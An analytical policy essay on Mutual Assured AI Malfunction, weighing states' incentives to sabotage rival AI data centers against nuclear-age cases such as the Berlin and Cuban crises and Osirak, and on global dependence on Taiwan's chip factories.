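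In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon questions whether the delay would be worth much. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, without ever being able to test the operation. The defender could add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks and randomize its plans. Fearon therefore expects nuclear powers to remain able to destroy one another's cities even if one of them reaches AGI first. He points out that the United States is vastly stronger than North Korea but has been unable to coerce it into giving up its nuclear weapons. If AI cannot change that, a state that falls behind has much less to fear, and a preventive attack is not worth the risk.

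This would restrain leaders only if they believed it. In the same collection, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that a state might attack because it fears a disarming first strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns of an "imperative to strike first" for a state that thinks its rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. Fearon makes the stronger case about what AI could do to a well-protected arsenal, but his argument is less reassuring about what a frightened government would do.

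### Striking before the rival does

A state considering preemption can make two mistakes. If it attacks a rival that would have held back, it starts a needless war, at a net cost k. If it waits and the rival attacks, it suffers more than it would have by going first, and g is the harm it could have saved. Let q be the chance, in the state's own estimate, that the rival is about to attack. Attacking is better than waiting when the expected saving exceeds the expected cost:

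q × g > (1 − q) × k

Rearranged, the state attacks when

q > k / (k + g)

| State | k | g | Attacks when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two equal rivals | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| An exposed state | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Its less exposed rival | 4 | 5 | 44% |

Going second would hurt the exposed state badly, so its threshold is low, and a one-in-four suspicion is enough for it to attack. Its less exposed rival would suffer little by going second, so its g is only 5. But it would also suffer little from retaliation, so it would lose only 4 from a mistaken attack. In this example, unequal exposure makes both sides quicker to attack than equal rivals would be, but this isn't always true. If the less exposed state's g were 2 instead of 5, its threshold would be 67 percent.

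Suppose an ambiguous incident leads each state to put the chance that the other will attack at 30 percent. The less exposed state would wait if it considered only its own threshold for striking first. But it can infer that 30 percent is enough to make the more exposed state attack, so it should expect an attack and has reason to go first. The more exposed state can foresee this too, which gives it more reason to expect an attack.

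Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each might shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling concluded that the vulnerability of weapons could matter more than their number. A state whose missiles can survive an attack can wait to find out whether a warning was false.

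States can arrive at this position without wanting war. In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Robert Jervis described how the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. He thought the problem was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when outsiders could not tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Protection for data centers is hard to classify as either, because it also makes it safer for their owner to attack others. According to Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's chapter in Kreps and colleagues, military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so a rival has trouble telling which systems to worry about.

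Robert Powell's formal models of nuclear crises, from the late 1980s, are less alarming than Schelling's example of the homeowner because states can also end the crisis by backing down. An advantage in going first therefore leads to war only if a state expects to be attacked anyway and would rather fight than concede.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out a first-strike threshold in Powell's tradition. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, and D the damage from retaliation if it fails. If we ignore the fixed cost of acting, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (1 − π)D/π. If D is 100, the prize must exceed about 11 when the chance of disarming the rival is 90 percent, 100 when it is 50 percent, and 900 when it is 10 percent. The threshold rises in proportion to D, so more destructive retaliation makes a first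 strike less attractive.

An attack on data centers usually doesn't disarm the rival, because its missiles, aircraft and ships are elsewhere. The rival can still use them to destroy the attacker's data centers. Going first would therefore save the exposed state very little, and g may be close to zero. If k is 10 and g is 0.5, the state's threshold rises from 25 percent to 95 percent. If g is zero, the threshold is 100 percent, and no amount of suspicion justifies a preemptive attack on the rival's compute.

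The result would change if the rival needed its data centers to carry out the attack. AI systems in those data centers might run its cyber operations or choose targets for its drones, so disabling the data centers would weaken the attack. The more an armed force relies on large data centers during a war, the larger g becomes. A state might also use its own AI for a cyberattack early in a crisis because it expected to lose the data centers that the AI runs on.

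Instead of attacking its rival's data centers, an exposed state could attack the weapons that threaten its own. Destroying a missile launcher before it fires protects what it would have hit, so g can be large. Exposed compute would add to the reasons to attack airfields, ships and launchers early. Fearon notes that American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, so the same pressure to strike early could exist there even if no data centers were at stake.

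Leaders in a crisis could often misjudge q because, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they may face huge streams of AI-generated data with very little time. But unless compute plays a direct part in the fighting, unequal exposure gives states a stronger motive for preventive attacks on data centers than for preemptive ones. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on the threat of such preventive attacks.

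### Whether MAIM would be stable

RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published the same month. They doubted that even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. They reasoned that a state that stops its program loses essentially as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so it may as well continue and hope to succeed.

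This overstates the case a little, because a state that gives up a bid for dominance keeps its data centers for other uses, while a state that is attacked loses both. But even a campus that costs tens of billions of dollars is a small loss to a government that believes the winner will dominate the world.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) focuses on that imbalance in *Refining MAIM* (2025), which argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last good one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. MIRI also reports that in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress but never halted it.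 The exercises are weak evidence about how real governments would act. Still, if sabotage only delays projects, a state would have to threaten wider harm to deter a determined rival. MAIM would then depend on punishment, which MIRI considers more likely than denial to lead to escalation.

Defending MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway, but argue that the threat would still be useful. The racing state would have to spend time and money on protection that could otherwise go to research. It might also avoid fully automated AI research if it knew that this was the most likely trigger for sabotage. If it went ahead anyway, other states would have good evidence of its intentions. They think that in practice no state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a response.

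The first part of that defense describes a long contest in which states repeatedly damage each other's projects. Unequal exposure would matter a great deal in such a contest. If both sides suffered one attack a year, and one needed three months to recover while the other needed nine, the slower side would fall steadily behind and have more reason to escalate.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy puts a 70 percent chance on Chinese leaders expecting to lose nearly all their power if only America had superintelligence. Given that belief, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that their attacks would set American AI back by half a year or more, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington would give way. Together, these imply about a 25 percent chance of the whole sequence. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, and the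 total would be 39 percent if each were ten points higher and 15 percent if each were ten points lower. Delaney also thinks that Chinese attacks on American data centers would seem less extreme if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

Part of the disagreement is about how many targets an attacker would need to destroy. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer such doubts by arguing that frontier development takes place in huge, conspicuous data centers with fragile supply chains. They are probably right that destroying a few targets would be enough to stop a single training run. Automated AI research may be harder to stop, because thousands of AI systems doing research would probably spend much of their computing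 on inference, which developers can spread across many sites more easily than training. Physical attack could therefore be least effective against the activity that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter.

Any attacker would also need to know when a project had become dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to monitor than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to demand inspections under threat of sabotage. MIRI finds this circular because a state must be able to detect violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them. Rehman and colleagues expected the two sides to watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

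Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would endanger peace in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair point about the underlying fear, but a published doctrine could still change what each state expects. If both governments announced that they were ready to attack each other's data centers, each would have reason to think an attack more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an explicit ladder of responses to have the opposite effect. No rivals have yet adopted such a doctrine, so neither prediction has been tested directly.

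Mazarr's most basic objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction worked because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides keeping the ability to strike first successfully. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney write that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, its source is usually clear, and the victim can almost certainly retaliate. They doubt that any of this would be equally true of an attack connected with AI.

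Hendrycks and Khoja reject the comparison because MAIM does not rely on retaliation and sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. But the strike condition shows why retaliation still matters. MAIM discourages dangerous projects by keeping the share that an attacker could disable high, and a high share also makes an attack worthwhile. Fear of retaliation in kind can hold back two equally exposed states, but a state that is much less exposed than its rival has less to fear and may be tempted to attack projects that pose little danger.

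MIRI leaves asymmetric cases out of its analysis, so its criticisms apply even in the conditions most favorable to MAIM. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), begins with an even simpler contest between the United States and China. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever its rival does, so both choose it. The contest becomes less stable when Root adds the possibility of preemptive strikes. Shared dangers such as the misuse of AI could create room for cooperation.

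Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world of mutual sabotage threats, the same rating they give to a race for dominance led by the American government. They rate it as medium if private companies continue to develop AI under light regulation. These ratings are judgments, like Delaney's percentages, but they count against the claim that MAIM is safer than continuing with light regulation.

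Mazarr is more optimistic that states will have little reason to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one state gains control over the rest. He says most reports on Chinese official thinking suggest that China's experts also see a gradual contest and no approaching moment of profound disadvantage. If that remains true, delaying a rival would seldom be worth a war. Both the case for MAIM and the fear of preventive attack that MAIM is supposed to control depend heavily on Hendrycks and Khoja's forecast of a sudden, overwhelming lead.

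### The exposed state's other choices

An exposed state that fears sabotage may speed up the AI project that the threat was meant to slow. Rehman and colleagues saw this as a serious weakness in MAIM, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack.

Fear of an accident may not restrain a side racing to build AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting keeps the peace. Its model of the race assumes that one player's waiting does not reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, so the catastrophe's severity does not affect the decision to go ahead. If both sides could verify that the other had slowed down, waiting would reduce the danger.

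Racing is especially risky for a state that its rival can easily attack. Suppose a rival initially values delaying country A at 25. It would gain about 17 from attacking A and lose 20, so it holds back. If A speeds up without becoming harder to attack, and the rival comes to value the delay at 50, it would gain 34 from attacking and still lose only 20, so it has reason to strike.

A state can also threaten to retaliate where its rival is more vulnerable. A country with exposed data centers might threaten the attacker's ships, trade or military bases. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to weigh that possibility before sabotaging an American project. They suggest that the United States could reject MAIM, promise massive retaliation for any attack, protect its data centers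 and conceal the state of its AI development. They admit this would be risky.

Fearon's account of nuclear crises helps explain how a state with exposed data centers could still deter an attack. He compares these crises to an auction in which both sides bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the stakes. In the example, attacking A gains the attacker 34 units. A threat to do 200 units of harm would deter the attack if the attacker saw a 17 percent chance that A would carry it out. Leaders might believe such a threat after a missile strike that killed many people. They would be less likely to believe that a government would risk nuclear war over damaged chips, especially if it could not prove who damaged them.

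A state that has fallen behind may be able to partly catch up without attacking. Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. That would narrow the gap and weaken the motive for a preventive strike, but a country short of chips could not run the stolen model on the same scale.

Mazarr favors formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI development. He recognizes that the two trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he also wants each to make its AI sector harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly propose deterring conflict by making the American AI sector more resilient. Both proposals would reduce the share of compute an attacker could expect to disable, but not immediately.

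### The danger period while defenses are unfinished

In the example, if country A spread its compute as widely as B, a rival's gain from attacking A would fall from 34 to 14, too little to make an attack worthwhile. But if the work took a year and the rival could see it happening, the rival might decide it had to attack before the work was finished.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A's AI project will become dangerous. Full delay would be worth 125 to the rival if it does and nothing if it doesn't, so the average is 50, as before. The rival will know the answer in a year, and an attack would still be worth as much then. It can attack now, or wait and attack only if the project proves dangerous.

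| A's plans | Rival's expected net gain from attacking now | Rival's expected net gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A stays concentrated | 14 | 26 |
| A finishes dispersing within the year | 14 | 6 |

If A stays concentrated, the rival does better by waiting, because it can still attack later and avoids a pointless war if the project turns out to be harmless. If A starts to disperse, a later attack would disable much less, so the rival does better by attacking immediately. Dispersal would make A safer once finished, but starting it leads a rival that would have waited to attack.

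Partial defenses may not remove the incentive to attack. In the earlier example, defenses that halved each weapon's chance of success against A's large site reduced A's expected loss from 69 to 51 percent. The attacker would still gain about 25 and lose 20. Attacking A would remain worthwhile until A's expected loss fell below 40 percent.

A state is most likely to get through this period safely if it builds its defenses early, before its rival places a high value on delay. If the possible benefit were half as large in every case, an immediate attack on A would do the rival more harm than good, and the rival would have no reason to hurry. Convincing assurances during construction could have the same effect. Uncertainty about the schedule could too, although a rival that did not know when the work would end might attack early to be safe.

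Hendrycks and Khoja expect protection against sabotage to take significant time and effort, so the dangerous period could be long. They also think a state that keeps hardening its project despite warnings reveals hostile intentions, which could make a rival more inclined to attack before the work is done. If states secured their projects against hackers and saboteurs but not against missiles, rivals would lose milder ways to interfere. *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence would then depend solely on the threat of ballistic attack, which it considers dangerously unstable.

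The exposed state might also strike first during the same months. It knows that its rival has reason to attack before the defenses are finished, so it will be more suspicious of the rival's military movements, and it still has a low threshold for using force because it has much to lose. Attacking the rival's data centers would do little to protect its own, so it would have more reason to attack the missiles and aircraft that threaten its data centers.

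## One-sided vulnerability in nuclear history

The strike conditions suggest that the less exposed of two rivals will be tempted to attack, and that the more exposed one will harden its forces, hide them or attack first. The best-documented tests of these predictions come from the nuclear age, when several governments had nuclear weapons or nuclear plants that an enemy could destroy. Enough records are now public to show what many of the leaders involved considered.

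### American bombers within Soviet reach

In the early 1950s the United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but few of its bombers could reach Soviet targets and return without overseas bases. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how to choose those bases, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter led the work. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) weighed each base's distance from its targets and supplies against its distance from the places an enemy could attack it from.

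Basing American bombers near the Soviet Union saved fuel and tanker aircraft, but it also made them easier for Soviet forces to reach. Wohlstetter (1958) estimated in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that the same Soviet resources could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power to nearby bases as to bases in the United States. The nearby bases would also have much less warning. By then, the Air Force had brought many bombers home and kept the overseas bases mainly for refueling, especially on the return flight. A bomber could still carry out its attack if the Soviets destroyed a base it needed only on the way back.

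Bombers based in the United States did not remain safe for long. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, warned that the defenses planned for the 1950s would be useless against intercontinental missiles that arrived with almost no warning. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) found that even Soviet bombers could destroy most of the force on the ground. The aircraft were unprotected at a few bases, the radar network had large gaps, and crews could not take off quickly enough after a warning. Adding bombers would not solve the problem, since one bomb could destroy many parked aircraft. RAND recommended about fifty measures, including wider radar coverage, shelters and spare airfields, at a cost of about 5 percent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defense.

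RAND's explanation of the danger was close to the first prediction. An enemy facing a large but unprotected force could win only by striking first, so "We would invite his attack." RAND also did not think that poor odds would deter an enemy. In November 1941, American staff officers thought Japan was unlikely to attack because an attack would be too risky. Japanese planners had spent months debating whether an attack on Pearl Harbor had a 40 or a 60 percent chance of success. Japan attacked even though most of them favored the lower figure.

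Some Americans wanted to solve the problem by striking the Soviet Union first. RAND answered that the American government needed too much time and consultation to keep such a decision secret. Even a preventive war would require protected bombers, because the Soviets might otherwise attack while the United States prepared.

The United States chose to protect its nuclear force. By 1961 it kept about a third of that force ready to launch at short notice and was moving toward missiles in underground silos and submarines. Carl Kaysen, a White House official under President Kennedy, recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the new missiles were meant to survive a Soviet attack and still do enough damage to deter one. He and his colleagues thought the planned number was at least twice what this required, but the Air Force wanted far more.

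The Soviet Union never attacked the exposed bombers, but this is weak evidence of restraint because the Soviets may have lacked the means to attack. RAND relied on intelligence forecasts of Soviet strength and thought they were probably too low. Kaysen, however, said that soon after Kennedy took office, his staff concluded that the United States was far ahead in missiles.

### The Berlin crisis of 1961

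The Soviet Union's weaker position became important in the summer of 1961, when its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened to give East Germany control of the access routes to West Berlin. The Western garrison in the city was tiny. If fighting began and went badly, the main American war plan called for an attack with up to 3,423 nuclear weapons, which planners expected to kill 54 percent of the Soviet population. The attack would also have struck Eastern Europe and China, even if China was not in the war.

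In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, Kaysen (1961) proposed preparing a much smaller first strike on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. He counted 88 unhardened aiming points: 46 at the Soviet bombers' home bases, 26 at bases they would use on the way to America, and 16 at missile sites. Strikes on the 26 could wait an hour, which left 62 for the first wave. He assumed that 21 American bombers could each hit two points, so 41 bombers would be enough, or 55 if a quarter dropped out on the way. He thought the raid would kill between 500,000 and one million Soviet citizens.

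The plan's great weakness was that it had to work almost perfectly. Kaysen was unsure how many missile sites there were, and some bombers or submarines might escape. He calculated that even a few megatons exploding on American cities could kill 5 to 13 million people. One of his estimates put the full Soviet force at 1,644 megatons, so an attack that destroyed 99 percent of it would leave about 16. Soviet missiles aimed at Europe would also remain until a later wave of attacks.

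*New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) describes what happened to Kaysen's proposal. Kennedy received a summary in September and asked whether a limited first strike was feasible. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bomber force, advised him to strike first if nuclear war became inevitable and the United States had located the key targets. There is no record that Kennedy replied, but he asked how long the Soviets needed to launch their missiles. The answer was between five minutes and three hours, depending on how ready they were. In October, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the existing plan and tacitly rejected Kaysen's.

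On October 10, Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, urged Kennedy to consider a full first strike if the crisis reached the point of using nuclear weapons. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze from Cornell University Press, he thought the United States could in some sense win if it struck first and might well lose if it waited. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, disagreed, and the official minutes record his view that neither side could be sure of winning by striking first. A week later Khrushchev dropped his deadline.

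The proposed attack was meant to follow a defeat on the ground in Europe. No fighting began, so Kennedy never had to decide whether to order it. Kaysen later said that he and his co-planner had little confidence in the plan and had wanted to see what one would look like, not to carry it out, though he conceded that making a plan can be the first step toward using it.

American forces were also vulnerable, which made the crisis more dangerous. Lemnitzer believed that the United States could not hold weapons in reserve because they might not survive an attack. Kaysen pointed out that if bombers took off on a false alarm and turned back, many would need about eight hours on the ground before they could fly again. Commanders who knew this might be reluctant to accept that the alarm was false.

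The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* summarizes later interviews with Soviet generals who had faced American superiority. They said they had consistently feared an American first strike in a crisis. For years they believed they needed the option of attacking first if they saw the United States preparing for war. American plans always included the same option. The interviews support the prediction that exposed states plan to preempt, though neither side struck first.

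### Missiles in Turkey and Cuba

In 1961 the United States began to install 15 Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey. They stood above ground and well within Soviet reach, as American AI data centers in the Gulf are within Iran's reach. Wohlstetter had criticized the plan three years earlier, asking why missiles would be safe where the Air Force considered bombers too vulnerable. The missiles burned liquid oxygen, which could not be kept in the tanks for long, so crews could not launch them at once. Unlike bombers, missiles could not be sent up on a warning and then recalled, so leaders would want to be surer before firing, and two governments would have to agree.

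Washington accepted these drawbacks to reassure its European allies after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. But missiles that were unlikely to survive an attack were useful mainly to a country that fired first. *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz, 2013) reports that they added to Soviet suspicions that the United States was considering a first strike. In 1961 Senator Claiborne Pell asked Kennedy's staff to imagine how Americans would feel about Soviet missiles in Cuba.

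The Soviet Union did not attack the Jupiters, but in 1962 it secretly sent its own missiles to Cuba. Schwarz, following the historians Sheldon Stern and Philip Nash, regards the Jupiters as a key reason. Other historians give more weight to Khrushchev's wish to protect Cuba from invasion or to make up for the Soviet shortage of intercontinental missiles. In all of these accounts, the weaker side looked for a quick way to reduce its disadvantage and tried to finish before its rival noticed.

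The missiles in Cuba were few, unprotected and close to American airfields, and many of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb them. On October 21, General Walter Sweeney of the Air Force described a plan to fly hundreds of sorties on the first day but admitted that he could not guarantee destroying every missile, according to McNamara's notes, discussed by the Cold War International History Project (2024). Kennedy announced a naval blockade the next day. He also feared that the Soviets would respond to an air attack by seizing West Berlin.

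The Jupiter missiles were easy to attack and had helped cause the Cuban missile crisis. To end the crisis, Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw them, and they were gone by April 1963. Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean, which were hard to find, took over their role.

### China's nuclear program

China was a different kind of target in 1963 because it had no nuclear weapons yet. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the American debate in "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'" (2000/01). Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be a grave danger. In July he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

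American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program with conventional bombing, raids by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan, and sabotage by agents. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, advised against all of these unless China had first committed major aggression. He doubted that the United States knew where all the important plants were, and thought an attack would delay the program by a few years at best. He also expected a Chinese bomb to change the military balance much less than Kennedy feared, so the delay would matter little.

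In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed, with his approval, that the United States should not launch an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities alone. They were still willing to explore joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on October 16. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it used enriched uranium. Their error supports Robert Johnson's doubts about how well the United States understood the program.

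In 1969 the Soviet Union was stronger than China, which had only a small nuclear arsenal and few means of delivering it. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border that March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear plants. Soviet officials also sounded out other governments.

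Chinese leaders took the threat seriously. They reopened talks about the border, and in October many of them left Beijing while the armed forces went on alert. City residents dug shelters. China had been moving industry inland since 1964, at first mainly out of fear of the United States.

The Soviet Union did not attack, and the public record does not show how close it came. Michael Gerson, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), argues that the threats were chiefly meant to force China to negotiate. If so, they succeeded. A strike would also have risked a long war with the world's most populous country, and American officials had indicated they would oppose it. This is the clearest of the cases in which a stronger state gained from its rival's exposure without using force.

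### Osirak

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli fighter-bombers destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Iran had bombed the site in September 1980 but done little damage. Iraq was far more exposed than Israel because much of its nuclear program depended on this one reactor, and Iraq, already at war with Iran, had little ability to retaliate.

Israel had tried other ways to stop Iraq's reactor project, including diplomatic pressure on France. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq intended to make nuclear weapons and that time was running out. Once the reactor was operating, bombing it could spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so Israel had to attack before then or accept the reactor. Begin also faced an election that month and doubted that his opponent would order the attack. He was in a similar position to a state whose rival is about to finish its defenses,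 because the reactor would soon become much harder to attack, even without fortification.

The attack destroyed the reactor but did not end Iraq's interest in a bomb. Drawing on Iraqi sources and interviews with Iraqi scientists, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011) that before the raid Iraq had been drifting toward a weapons capability without a firm commitment to build one. The reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to produce any secretly. After the raid, Saddam Hussein began a secret weapons program with far more money and staff. It relied on enriching uranium, which was slower and more difficult but did not need a large, visible reactor.

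Iraq still had no bomb ten years after Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, as the raid's defenders can fairly point out, but its new program was much harder to attack. When the United States and its allies bombed Iraq in 1991, they knew about only a few of its nuclear sites, and inspectors found many more after the war. Iraq's response fits the prediction that an exposed state will hide what it cannot defend. It also suggests that a successful strike can make the victim more determined and leave the attacker less able to strike again.

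### How often states attacked

The less exposed side considered or threatened an attack in five of these episodes: the United States over Berlin, Cuba and China; the Soviet Union over China; and Israel over Osirak. Of these, only Israel attacked. If we add two later cases, Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 and the Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the less exposed side attacked in three of the seven cases.

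Neither figure is a usable estimate of the likelihood of attack. Historians study these cases because a strike happened or nearly happened, so the sample leaves out the many exposed states that nobody thought of attacking. Three of the first five cases are American, largely because the United States has released far more records than the Soviet Union or China. The cases counted as "considered" also range from Kaysen's rough calculation to months of Israeli preparation.

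Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps tried to reduce this problem in "Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" (2010) by comparing nuclear programs that states attacked, or considered attacking, with those they did not. They found that states were most likely to attack or consider it when they felt highly threatened by the country running the program, for example because the two had recently fought. This finding fits the view that exposure matters only when a rival also has a strong motive.

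The reasons for restraint are more informative than the number of cases. During the Berlin and Cuban crises, American leaders could not be sure of destroying every Soviet weapon. American planners expected that an attack on China would only delay its nuclear program and would do serious political damage. The three states that were attacked had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China had none in early 1964 either, yet it was not attacked, so the lack of a nuclear deterrent was not enough to provoke an attack.

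The exposed states mostly behaved as predicted. The United States protected its bombers and later put missiles in silos and submarines, China prepared its cities and moved industry inland, and Iraq hid its program. None of them launched a preemptive attack, although both superpowers kept plans for one.

### How data centers differ from nuclear forces

A nuclear force is itself the means of retaliation, so an attacker that destroyed enough American bombers in the 1950s might have escaped punishment. A state that loses its data centers can still retaliate. The fear of being disarmed, which made Lemnitzer and the Soviet generals favor using nuclear weapons early, therefore applies much less to data centers.

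But partial success is worth more against data centers than against nuclear forces. Kaysen's raid could have destroyed 99 percent of the Soviet force and still led to millions of American deaths, whereas disabling half of a rival's compute would be useful to an attacker. A state that only wanted to delay an AI project would therefore not be restrained by the need for near-perfect success, as American leaders were in 1961 and 1962.

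China's plants and Osirak are closer parallels, because they were built to create future power and could not be used to retaliate. But they belonged to governments and had few other users. Most large data centers belong to companies and may serve banks, hospitals and customers in many countries, so an attack could harm states that have no part in the rivalry. Protection is also harder to arrange. The US Air Force could order its bombers home, but a company chooses a site largely for its electricity, land and cost, and has little reason to pay for defenses that mainly benefit national security.

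A state could attack a data center without nuclear weapons or mass killing. Kaysen estimated that his plan for a limited raid during the Berlin crisis would kill at least half a million people, while a strike on a remote campus might kill very few. Leaders who would never have approved Kaysen's raid might find such a strike much easier to order.

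## Taiwan's chip factories as a shared point of exposure

Many of the chips in both American and Chinese data centers come from Taiwan, an island about 130 kilometers off the Chinese coast. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them for the firms that design them, such as Nvidia and Google. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. A war or blockade could therefore cut off the supply of new chips to American data centers without damaging the data centers themselves.

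### Why the best chips come from Taiwan

A foundry manufactures chips to other firms' designs. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). It earned nearly $40.2 billion that quarter. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026), which draws on the same market research, reports that Samsung earned $3.26 billion and SMIC, China's largest foundry, earned just over $3 billion.

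Those figures include simpler chips for cars and appliances. TSMC's lead is larger in AI, and DW credits it with more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer processes that fit more circuitry into the same area. Nvidia's recent accelerators use 4- and 3-nanometer processes.

*Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a book by Taiwan's representative in Singapore, includes two forecasts of chip factory capacity. The research firm TrendForce expects Taiwan's share of advanced capacity to fall from 68 percent in 2021 to 56 percent in 2030, while the American share rises from 18 to 24 percent. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute, which counts only processes of 6 nanometers and below, forecasts shares of 61 percent for Taiwan, 16 percent for the United States and 1 percent for China in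 2029. Both forecasts probably understate how much AI depends on Taiwan, because they count Intel and Samsung factories that make few of the leading AI chips.

TSMC got so far ahead partly because it pools orders from many customers, which lets it pay for factories that few chip designers could afford on their own. It plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Government support also helped. RealClearPolicy's *Revive Taiwan's 'Silicon Shield'* (2022) cites estimates that it accounts for 40 to 70 percent of Asia's cost advantage in chipmaking.

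An AI processor also needs advanced packaging, the step that joins it to its high-bandwidth memory. TSMC's version, called CoWoS, mounts the two side by side on a base that carries the wiring between them. Zeng (2026) reports that TSMC has raised its target to 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month. (A wafer is the silicon disc on which many chips are made at once.) But Taiwan News expects packaging capacity to stay tight this year, with overflow orders going to the Taiwanese firms ASE and Siliconware and to Amkor, an American company. Packaging is a second reason the United States can't count a processor made in Arizona as independent of Taiwan.

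### Moving or restarting a factory

In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators that TSMC was "a whole system, and you cannot simply relocate it" (Taipei Times, 2022). The system includes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip and come only from the Dutch company ASML, and American tools that chipmakers cannot easily replace. It also includes thousands of engineers who know how to keep these machines working together, and suppliers of chemicals, parts and repairs that have clustered around the factories over decades. Tung writes that an overseas plant without such suppliers nearby has higher costs and is harder to coordinate. Several Taiwanese materials firms are following TSMC to Arizona, but most are moving only part of their business.

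TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020, and the first factory reached volume production of 4-nanometer chips around the end of 2024. The company has finished the building for the second factory, and Chen expected the machines to start arriving in the fourth quarter of 2026 (*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). Observer puts the start of high-volume production in the third quarter of 2027. On that schedule, installing and testing the equipment takes most of a year even in peacetime, when builders, suppliers and TSMC's Taiwanese engineers are all available.

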